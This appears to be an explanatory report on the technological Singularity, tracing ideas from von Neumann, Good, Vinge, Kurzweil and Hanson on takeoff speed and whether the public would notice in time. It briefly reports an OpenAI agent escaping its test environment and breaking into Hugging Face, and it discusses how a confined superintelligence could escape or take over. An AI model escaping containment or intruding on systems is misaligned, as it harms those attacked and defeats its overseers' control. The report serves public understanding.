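# The Singularity: how fast it could happen and whether ordinary people would notice in time

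## What the Singularity is and what noticing it in time means

The technological Singularity, or "the Singularity", is a hypothetical turning point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive technical progress, and human affairs change so fast or so deeply that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. Most writers expect that intelligence to be artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that once required human thought. The idea dates from the 1950s. In 2026, people who run AI companies began saying publicly that the change had started.

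This report asks two questions. Would machines take months, a decade or many decades to go from about as able as people to far more able? And would ordinary people, who do not build AI and cannot see what its builders see, realise what was happening while they could still affect how it went? A slower change would leave them more time to notice. The answers also depend on what "the Singularity" means, and people have used the term for at least four things.

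### Four meanings of one word

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann said that technical change was accelerating and seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human life could not continue in its familiar form. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which a machine good enough at designing machines builds a better one, which then builds an even better one, with each step faster than the last. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, saw the Singularity as a limit to prediction, because nobody can foresee what minds greater than human minds will do. The futurist Ray Kurzweil places it on a smooth curve of technical progress, which he uses to predict a date of around 2045.

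Von Neumann's remark survives only in a recollection by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, which Vinge (1993) cites in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge observed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge himself thought a Singularity required superhuman minds. Without them, he expected a surplus of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the field into three schools (accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion) and pointed out that their modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to predict what life will be like in 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, the forecast contradicts Vinge, who held that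 nobody can predict past that point, and Good, because machines that redesign themselves would depart from the old trend. Each school also implies a different sign to watch for. An intelligence explosion requires AI systems that design their successors without people directing the work, which an outsider could in principle check. An event horizon would show up as forecasts that keep failing. Accelerating change follows a smooth curve, so no particular event need mark the Singularity.

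The declarations of 2026 ran into this problem. On 25 July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had posted much the same on X three days before, and in May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said humanity was in the "foothills". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* compared these statements and found a different position behind each. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that neither he nor Altman really believed machines had crossed the threshold, given that Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Russell and Altman can both be right, because Russell was applying something close to Good's test while Altman was describing a point on a curve.

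Even people who agree on a definition can disagree about whether the singularity has begun. In TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), two South African experts both used self-improving AI as the test but disagreed about whether the systems of 2026 met it. Academics quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) said they did not, because AI could not yet learn on the run or make itself smarter.

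### Exponential growth, and growth that is faster

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same. A quantity that doubles every year is 1,024 times its starting size after ten years, and it can keep doubling every year indefinitely. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the next half a year, the next a quarter, and so on. The first $n$ doublings take $2 - 1/2^{n-1}$ years, which is less than 2 however large $n$ is, so infinitely many doublings would fit within two years.

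| Time since the start | Size, doubling every year | Size, each doubling taking half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 2 |
| 18 months | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 months | 3.4 | 8 |
| 22.5 months | 3.7 | 16 |
| 24 months | 4 | no finite value |

Mathematicians use the word singularity for a point where a formula stops giving a finite answer, like the last point in the right-hand column. The table also shows most of the difficulty of noticing in time. At twelve months the two quantities are the same size. Someone who waits for three doublings, to be sure that the doubling time is shrinking, has three months left before the singularity.

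One famous curve of this kind has already failed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to 24 historical estimates of the world's population, and the formula went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population was then doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026) explained in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, by the formula, it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Each doubling takes about half the time remaining, as in the two-year example. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

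The formula gave more than 25 billion people by 2020, but the United Nations estimate for 2024 was about 8.2 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), population growth peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963, although the formula required it to keep rising, and the totals did not fall behind the forecast until around 1993. So for about thirty years after the peak, anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast was still accurate.

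Real processes stop short of infinity because they use up something finite or include a step that takes a fixed amount of time. By the end of 2025, von Foerster's formula implied that the human population would double in less time than a pregnancy lasts. He seems to have understood that this couldn't happen. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that he wrote tongue in cheek and expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population down. For AI, the likely limits are chips, electricity and the time experiments take. Even the strongest version of the intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky set out ends at physical limits, though by then machines are vastly more capable than people.

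Researchers disagree about that last clause. World population has grown since 1960, but only from about 3 billion to more than 8 billion, and AI could likewise level off at a finite level well past human ability. AI progress can follow a faster-than-exponential curve only if each improvement brings the next one sooner, and researchers have since tried to measure whether that happens.

The importance of plain exponential growth is also hard to see, because the curve looks the same from every point on it. If something doubles every year, the coming year will always add as much as has accumulated so far, and the level a year ago will always be half the present one. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) announced that the "takeoff", the period between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it, was under way and felt "much less weird" than it should. Altman wrote that progress always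 looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and that living through it will probably feel manageable. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, made the same observation about the curve in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He warned that if every point on the curve feels like the critical one, the feeling isn't evidence that any of them is, and people will be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight.

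Seth's argument is sound for exponential growth. It is weaker where doubling times shrink, because then the dates do differ, and someone who measures the doubling time at intervals can detect the difference. The table suggests they may not detect it soon enough.

### Three steps of noticing, three groups of people

"Noticing" covers three steps, and people can stop after any of them:

- They have heard of it.
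- They recognise its scale, which means they understand that this would be a larger change than the arrival of the internet or the smartphone.
- They act on it, for instance by voting differently, organising, or passing a law.

Vinge's 1993 essay already allowed that people might hear of the Singularity and still not recognise it. He expected the idea to become commonplace as the event drew near, but thought the event might still be a great surprise. He also allowed that governments might recognise the danger and fail to act, or act to no effect. He thought progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was terrified of it. In his view, each advance in automation brought such a large economic or military advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

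Pollsters can easily ask whether people have heard about the Singularity, but recognition is harder to measure because a person can agree that AI will change everything and still plan a career and a pension exactly as before.

People are also unlikely to take these steps at the same time. Those inside AI companies work with systems before anyone else can use them. Officials and outside experts depend largely on what the companies tell them and what they can test for themselves. Ordinary people learn mostly from the news and the products they use. Insiders sometimes tell the other groups publicly what they see. On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists, bankers and policymakers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that the Singularity had begun. He posted the speech two days later in his newsletter, as *Import AI 477* (Clark,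 2026). His evidence included public results in mathematics and biology, and an internal figure that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He quoted Vinge, but he described science moving so quickly that people struggle to keep up, which is closer to von Neumann's idea. The speech is good evidence of what one insider believes but much weaker evidence that he is right, partly because he helps run a company that sells these systems.

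Insiders do not always notice first, either. Vinge thought that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers involved. A smaller surprise of that sort came in July 2026, when an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agent as the intruder only days later. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, so TechCentral slightly overstated the case when it concluded that "for a week nobody knew".

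### What counts as "in time"

People notice in time if their warning time is longer than their response time. Warning time runs from when enough people recognise the change to when nothing they do can alter the outcome. Response time is how long it takes them to do something effective.

Suppose a country needs three years to pass a law and enforce it. If the change takes ten years and the public recognises it after four, there are six years of warning, and the law arrives in time. If the change takes two years and the public recognises it after one, there is only one year of warning, and the law arrives two years late, even though the public recognised the change sooner than in the first case. Whether people notice in time therefore depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. The end of the warning period is hard to place and may differ between outcomes. A government can still compensate people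 for lost jobs years after the event, while lost control over a machine might be impossible to recover.

Ordinary people are at a disadvantage because they tend to recognise the change later and have slower ways to respond. They act through elections, courts and legislatures, which are slow, whereas a company can switch off a model in an afternoon if it decides to.

One remedy is earlier recognition, and another is preparing the response in advance. In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare mechanisms for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, though not necessarily to use them, in case automated AI research outpaced the institutions meant to track it. Such preparation would shorten the response time but wouldn't change the warning time.

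Would people notice in time, then? There are three main answers.

One answer is that the Singularity will be obvious. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, describes Kurzweil's version as an unmistakable break, in which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and technical progress becomes impossible to predict. A smooth curve can produce such a break if it rises steeply enough within one lifetime. If this answer is right, signs should appear early and in places where anyone can look, such as economic statistics and daily work.

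Another is that people will notice only afterwards. Seth's point about exponential curves leads to this conclusion, and so does a comparison by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports. Someone who falls into a black hole notices no change when they cross the event horizon, the boundary from which there is no return. If Bostrom is right that the Singularity would be similar, the warning time could be zero or less, even for people who were paying attention. Yudkowsky uses "event horizon" differently, as a label for Vinge's view that nobody can see past the boundary from outside.

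The remaining answer is that people will notice but won't do enough, or anything, about it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, gave the reason in the July statement: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Vinge gave much the same reason in 1993. In that case, widespread alarm could appear in opinion surveys years before the Singularity and still not change what happens.

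## 1958 to 1993: Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's list of signs

Von Neumann died in February 1957, and his remark appeared the next year in an obituary that his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and wrote that history seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity".

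This is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. In the previous sentence, Ulam quoted him directly on his worry that people might lose interest in abstract science, but the sentence about the singularity has no quotation marks, and its grammar doesn't make clear which of the two friends made the comparison. Ulam (1957) had also told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter about the first draft, that he wrote it in haste to meet a deadline. The singularity sentence gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention thinking machines.

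The word "essential" may have been a technical choice, since both men were mathematicians. In any region around an essential singularity, however small, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, rather than just growing toward infinity. If either man meant the term strictly, he was describing a future that nobody could predict, which is close to Vinge's later idea.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

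Machines enter the argument with Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be a better designer than the people who designed it, and could design a machine better than itself.
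3. The new machine would be a better designer again, and would design a still better one.

Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Designing a machine on paper is an intellectual activity, though building and testing one also takes materials and time. Good's definition therefore implies that the machine would be a better designer than any single person. But teams design computers, and a machine could be better than every engineer in the world individually and still be worse than ten thousand of them working together.

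A larger gap is that the argument does not specify the size of each improvement. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some measure of ability, its successor scores 150, and each machine after that gains half as much as the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 200. All of Good's steps hold in this example, yet there is no intelligence explosion.

Good didn't say how long each step would take, although the word "explosion" suggests that the steps come faster and faster. Vinge made that claim explicit in 1993, writing that he saw no reason why progress would not create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". That is a reasonable guess, but no one can rely on it much until someone measures whether improvements in AI get bigger or smaller, and whether they come faster or slower.

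The argument also depends on someone building the first ultraintelligent machine. In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could get ultraintelligence by spending twice as much. He offered no evidence for that figure. If he was right, takeoff would be short, because doubling the budget would be enough to go from a machine of ordinary human ability to one far beyond it.

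Good also concluded from Bowden's remark that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. In this earliest full statement of the idea, he found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction mentioned it.

The paper's best-known line is that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The proviso applies only to whether people could then stop inventing, and the explosion itself would happen whether or not the machine was docile. The proviso is also circular, because people would have to trust the machine's instructions for controlling it before they knew how to control it.

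Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of such a machine, which would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. This is slightly unfair, because Good wrote that the human race might become redundant. He also cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". Still, he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. Someone who believes that has a reason to hurry and little reason to work out how the public might object in time.

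Vinge thought people couldn't keep the machine locked up if it wasn't docile. He asked his readers to imagine being confined to their homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. If a captor took ten seconds to answer a question, the prisoner would have the equivalent of nearly four months to plan. He also thought that building strict rules into the machine's mind wouldn't work, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would prefer machines without them.

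Good put the chance of an ultraintelligent machine being built in the twentieth century at better than even, but none was. His guesses about the method have proved more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network (a machine built from many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells) that would learn by reinforcement and handle ordinary language well. He also expected some advance notice. He thought people and machines working closely together would perform the best intellectual feats for a while, and that their successes would probably attract large grants by about 1980. He wrote that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small". These are weak signs, because talk and small prototypes can go on for decades.

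### Vinge before 1993: a magazine column and a novel

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, by his own later account, reproduced in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He published the idea in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for *Omni* magazine. Some accounts misdate the piece, including History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, which gives January 1993. The dictionary prints the passage under 1983, and Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece under January 1983 as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

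In that piece he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, and claimed that it already troubled some science-fiction writers. Anyone setting a story more than a century ahead, he argued, now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for readers to understand its world.

Three years later he found another way round the problem. The characters in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) have spent long periods sealed in bubbles where no time passes. Everyone else vanished at some point in the twenty-third century, while they were inside. By the time of the main story, according to Publishers Weekly, 50 million years have passed and about 300 people are left.

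The survivors disagree about what happened. According to TV Tropes, their theories include a final war, hostile aliens and the Singularity, and the empty Earth holds no clear evidence for any of them. The SF Encyclopedia notes that the book only implies the Singularity took place. The Libertarian Futurist Society's review (1987) reported that Vinge was more direct in his afterword, where he predicted a change in humanity that his readers might live through.

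A novel can't show what would really happen, but this one raises the possibility that people might not recognise the Singularity even afterwards. The survivors know that something enormous occurred and have as much time as they like to investigate it, but they have no account from anyone who was there. People outside AI companies could be in a milder version of this position, able to compare the world before and after a change without having seen the change itself. Unlike those outsiders, though, some of the characters entered stasis early enough to miss the years leading up to the Singularity, when Vinge later expected the signs to appear.

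### The 1993 essay: four routes and a range of dates

Vinge described those years in the essay he presented at a NASA symposium in Ohio in March 1993. Vinge gave four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
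- People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhumanly intelligent themselves.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge thought it would be easier to amplify human intelligence with networks and better connections to computers than to build intelligence from nothing, because the hardest problems were already solved in the human brain. He also thought that most people doing this work did not recognise it as a path to superhuman intelligence. The internet was progressing fastest of the projects he listed, and he suggested that it might bring on the Singularity first. The signs depend on the route, so people watching for a computer to become superintelligent would miss a Singularity that arrived through ordinary office software and faster connections, and the developers might miss it too.

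Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine of the kind he described, though as of 2026 the wider range had four years left.

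He used an analogy from evolution to support the claim that progress would then be much faster. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because a change is tested only when animals live or die with it. People can imagine what would happen if they tried something, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that a machine running such simulations at much higher speed would bring as great a change as the one from animals to people, and that developments people had expected to take a million years might come within the next century.

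The analogy is good evidence that a new kind of intelligence can change how fast things happen, because it has happened once, but it is poor evidence about how long the change takes. Vinge used the rise of humankind as his only guide to what the world might be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, but that rise took many thousands of years. People also still had to test what they imagined, and someone who thinks of a new medicine in an afternoon can still need years to find out whether it works.

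### How the approach would look

Vinge then asked how the approaching Singularity would spread across "the human world view". He believed science-fiction writers had felt it first, because their job is to describe particular futures in detail, and they had begun to run into "an opaque wall". He expected people in other creative work to meet the same wall later.

Vinge expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press for some time. He thought they would have a point, since it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before computers were as powerful as a brain. He cited a workshop held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, where most participants thought such computers were ten to forty years away, so between 2002 and 2032. He expected the software to take longer still, with many false starts. If he was right, sceptics would make correct predictions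 for decades, and ordinary people would have good reason to keep believing them when they were finally wrong.

Meanwhile, automation would climb to higher and higher-level jobs. Vinge noted that programs for algebra and engineering design had already taken over much low-level drudgery, and he thought that truly productive work was being left to an ever smaller elite. The old predictions of true technological unemployment, in which machines leave people without work to move on to, would "finally come true". Vinge wrote that "we are seeing" this in the NASA text, but "we will see" in the version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), so the passage is better read as a forecast than as a claim about employment in 1993.

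Ordinary people would be less likely to miss unemployment than any of Vinge's other signs, and governments already collect statistics on it. But by writing "finally", Vinge concedes that earlier predictions of it were wrong. People who have lived through several false alarms about machines taking all the jobs will reasonably want a lot of evidence before believing the next one.

Vinge's last early sign was that ideas would spread faster and even the most radical would quickly become commonplace. When he started writing, an idea of his might take decades to reach the general culture. By 1993, according to the NASA text, this seemed to take about eighteen months. He admitted that he might be losing his imagination as he got older. The magazine version does not include this passage.

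Vinge then compared the Singularity to a shock wave. When air flows past a blunt object faster than sound, a shock wave forms some distance in front of the object, and the gap shrinks as the flow gets faster. He wrote that the Singularity likewise moves closer as people accelerate. If the comparison holds, faster progress leaves less warning, which is the same problem that shrinking doubling times create.

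Vinge gave no dates for these signs. Most of them would also appear if computers became extremely useful and then stopped improving. Someone who saw all of them in 2026 could therefore conclude that automation was advancing quickly, but could not tell from them whether a Singularity would follow.

### A familiar idea and a surprising event

Vinge seems to contradict himself about whether people will see the Singularity coming. He expected it to "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs", but in the next sentence he wrote that it may still come as a great surprise.

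Both could be true if the surprise is about timing. Everyone in an earthquake zone knows there will be a big earthquake, but nobody knows the day. Vinge supported this reading when he imagined the researchers protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been tweaking some parameters. If the last step is a sudden jump, people can follow the trend for years without learning when the jump will come. They can still prepare, as people in earthquake zones do when they strengthen buildings, but they have to do it before they have proof that they need to.

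He also called the event "a greater unknown". People might predict roughly when it would happen and still have no idea what would follow. That would make it difficult to pass a law against it, because nobody could describe what to ban.

Vinge's list of signs also suggests, though he did not say so, that familiarity with the idea of the Singularity could help make its arrival a surprise. If even the most radical ideas soon become commonplace, this one will too, and people rarely change their plans because of something they have been hearing about for years.

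### The signs of a Singularity that never comes

Vinge also tried to imagine what people would see if he was wrong. A minority at the 1992 workshop suspected that single brain cells do far more computing than most scientists believed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If so, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvements.

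Vinge described what would happen if machines couldn't take over the design of machines, as Good had assumed they could. Chips would become too complicated for people to improve, and progress would stall. There would be some very powerful hardware, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably see this period as a golden age, even though it would also be the end of progress. So people might misread this outcome too, and enjoy the technology for years before they realised that it had stopped advancing.

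The clock speed of individual processors stalled in the mid-2000s after climbing for decades, but chipmakers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip and running more processors side by side. Anyone tracking only clock speed would have wrongly concluded that hardware progress was over.

By 2003 Vinge thought he had left out the strongest argument against a Singularity, which was that engineers might get all the raw computing power they needed but never manage to organise it into anything superhuman. He added this argument in notes that appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). Hardware could then keep improving for years without the levelling-off he had told people to look for in 1993, so people watching for that sign wouldn't learn that the Singularity wasn't coming.

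## 1999 to 2018: sudden or gradual, and what outsiders would see

In the years after Vinge's essay, people who took the Singularity seriously argued more about how long it would take than whether it would happen. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, distinguished between soft and hard takeoffs. In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people may still disagree afterwards about when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, it takes perhaps less than 100 hours, and nothing obvious comes before it. Most later writers call these slow and fast takeoffs.

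In a soft takeoff, outsiders see evidence for years, but there is no particular day on which to react. Vinge was hopeful about this kind. A hard takeoff happens on a particular day, and outsiders have no reason to prepare beforehand. Vinge compared it to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought it might be impossible to plan for.

### Kurzweil's smooth curve

Vinge listed Kurzweil among the writers who expected a soft takeoff. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which built on a book he published in 1999, Kurzweil reached his dates in four steps:

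1. He plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money would buy, from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to modern chips. Each kind of device improved quickly and then levelled off, but a new kind always took over, so the overall curve stayed smooth.
2. He estimated that a human brain performs about $10^{16}$ calculations per second.
3. He extended the curve to the point where $1,000 would buy that much computing, which was around 2020.
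4. He allowed time for scientists to scan the brain and copy its methods. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, by convincing a judge in a typed conversation that it was a person, by 2029. He put the Singularity at 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to exceed all human intelligence about a billion times over.

Even a large error in the second step would change the forecast fairly little. If the brain does a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil thought, computers would need ten more doublings to match it, which takes ten years at one doubling a year. His forecast depends much more on whether the curve continues and whether enough computing power leads to intelligence.

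Critics have mostly objected to how Kurzweil chose his data. Besides the computing curve, he drew a chart of major events from the origin of life to the personal computer, on which the gaps between events shrink steadily. The biologist PZ Myers argued that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil answered with fifteen lists of major events compiled by other people, which showed the same pattern. But people who compile such lists all know recent events in more detail than distant ones, so the fifteen lists can share the same bias. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that the chart measures time backwards from the present, so it would show a singularity just ahead whenever anyone drew it.

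The objection is weaker against the computing curve, because engineers can measure speed and price. Kurzweil still had to choose which machines to plot, but the trend is too large for that choice to have created it. He also expected a supercomputer to match the brain's raw computing power by 2010, and Japan's K computer reached $10^{16}$ calculations per second in 2011. Anyone checking the hardware would have thought he was nearly on schedule. But nobody had a machine that could think like a person, and daily life had barely changed.

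Others doubted that any curve could justify such a forecast. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Nordmann called the whole story sweeping and dramatic but wrong, and attacked following exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Vinge replied in the same magazine issue, which Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008) summarises. He agreed that people who use trends for outright forecasts are likely to embarrass themselves, but thought the trends at least made a Singularity possible. Gordon Moore, of Moore's law, told the magazine he was a sceptic but admitted he did not know why.

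If Kurzweil is right, outsiders will see computers get cheaper and more capable every year, and people will gradually add machine intelligence to their own. The clearest sign on his timetable is a machine passing the Turing test in 2029. Someone who ignored everything until then would still have sixteen years of warning before the Singularity in 2045, which is enough time to pass laws.

### Hanson's growth modes

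Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looked at the size of the world economy instead of computers. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) used 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. The best-fitting curve of the kind von Foerster had used went to infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10 percent on average. A series of ordinary exponentials, each growing much faster than the last, missed by less than 2 percent.

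Hanson called these exponentials growth modes. His preferred version has three, plus the earlier growth of animal brains as a reference point.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | unknown | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 160 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 240 times | 7.6 |
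| Industry | 6.3 years | about 150 times | more than 9.2 so far |

In 2000, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, not every 6.3 years. Hanson explained the difference by saying that the shift from farming to industry was still under way and that industry would not become the larger part until about 2020.

Hanson assumed the next mode would be faster than industry by about as much as earlier modes had been faster than their predecessors. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing that by 150, 160 or 240 gives a new doubling time of between about 1.4 and 2.2 weeks, close to his figures of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would grow by a factor of about 67 million in a year.

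Hanson returned to the idea for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He wrote that the economy was doubling every 15 years, that the next mode should be 60 to 250 times faster, and that the new doubling time would be between a week and a month. But starting from 15 years, the new doubling time would be between about three weeks and three months. The published range fits the 6.3-year figure from the earlier paper. The error makes little difference to the conclusion, since an economy that doubled every three months would still be unlike anything in history.

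The method is much worse at predicting when the next mode will begin. When Hanson assumed that each mode lasts about the same number of doublings, his preferred model gave dates of 1976 and 1996, which had already passed. If industry instead lasts as many doublings as the growth of brains did, the next mode arrives around 2072. He also tested the model using only data up to 1900. It gave almost the right doubling time for the industrial mode, 6.4 years, but put the main transition in 2060 instead of 2020. If that is typical, people could know roughly how fast the change would be and still be wrong by decades about when it would come.

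### How much warning Hanson's model gives

The warning time in Hanson's model depends on how smoothly one mode gives way to another. He combined an old economy of size $x$ and a new one of size $y$ with the formula

$$C(x,y) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}.$$

If $a$ is 1, the two add up. A large $a$ makes the switch sharp, and an $a$ close to zero makes it gradual. Hanson estimated $a$ at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other grow.

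He then worked through an example in which the next transition is as gradual as the industrial one and first has a noticeable effect in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Even this gradual version gives at most six years of warning, and probably less, because the first effect is small. The growth rate in 2041 would be 6 percent higher than otherwise, for example 5.3 percent a year instead of 5 percent, and ordinary booms and recessions change it by more than that. In the 2008 article, Hanson started counting only once growth had clearly departed from its usual fluctuations. Within three years of that point, output would begin doubling every year, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

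Earlier signs may appear outside the totals. Hanson's model implies that a new mode starts small and grows at its own fast rate long before it is large enough to affect the whole economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Someone counting journals in 1750 could have seen the growth rate of the future economy, but would have had no particular reason to count them. Hanson also noted that small things that grow quickly almost always slow down as the size of the economy limits them. By 2000, computer hardware had been doubling every one or two years for decades. This made it a candidate for the next mode, but no one could tell from its growth rate whether it would be one of the rare exceptions.

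Hanson thought the next mode would probably come from machines that could replace human labour, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. A technology that transformed only one sector would soon run into diminishing returns. He compared the tasks machines do best to an ocean and the tasks people do best to land. The water rises as machines improve. A small rise floods little where the land is steep, but if many human jobs lie on a wide plateau, one more small rise could flood almost all of them.

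This picture explains how steady technical progress could have a sudden effect. It also suggests that ordinary people's pay would be a misleading sign. When machines get better at some tasks, the remaining human tasks often become more valuable. Mass production of cars, for example, raised the wages of machinists and car designers. Many workers could therefore see their wages rise until shortly before machines took over their work. Hanson expected the wealth of anyone who owned land or machine-making businesses to grow about as fast as the economy, and interest rates to rise to match.

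The main weakness of these arguments is the data. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so economists infer it from population estimates, which are partly guesses. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built another statistical model of long-run growth conceded that the data were so bad that advanced mathematics might reveal no more than a verbal debate would. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern. There are also only three modes from which to infer one.

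Hanson was more cautious than some of his readers may have realised. In the December 2000 version of the paper, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. He later complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the opening of the 2008 article was too bold. In the magazine's version, he expected a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, while his last draft had called such a change possible.

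### One project or many firms

In that article, Hanson mentioned that a few people imagined a single machine going through a whole series of innovations "by itself, unnoticed, within a week", and then taking over the world. He found it unlikely. Yudkowsky thought something like it was a serious possibility, and in November 2008 the two began to debate the question on the blog where they both wrote.

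Hanson began by observing that some tools help people improve other tools, and that these relationships can form loops. For example, better machine tools make better computers, and better computers help to design machine tools. Such loops are part of ordinary economic growth. He then imagined a company that claimed it could run a whole loop by itself and outgrow everyone else. He argued that investors should be very doubtful of this claim, because improvements usually depend on contributions from many firms.

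Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to rewrite its own program would be a new kind of loop, because the thing being improved would also be doing the improving. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. As long as each neutron led to less than one further neutron on average, any reaction died away. The last layer was much like the others, but it raised the figure very slightly above one, and the reaction then sustained itself and grew. Fermi had calculated in advance roughly when this would happen, but the people of Chicago did not know that the reactor existed.

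The two men disagreed mainly about what intelligence consists of. If it comes from a few deep insights, one team might find the last of them and move far ahead before other teams could copy its work. If it comes from a huge collection of knowledge and small improvements, no single team is likely to have enough of them, and each team will gain by trading with the others.

Each side had a precedent. Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to a species that dominates the planet. Hanson pointed to the economy, where even very successful firms have rarely outgrown all the others put together. Neither case is close enough to settle the matter. Other apes couldn't copy human brains, whereas rival companies can hire one another's engineers. But the comparison with ordinary firms is also imperfect, because a company can hide software much more easily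 than it can hide a factory.

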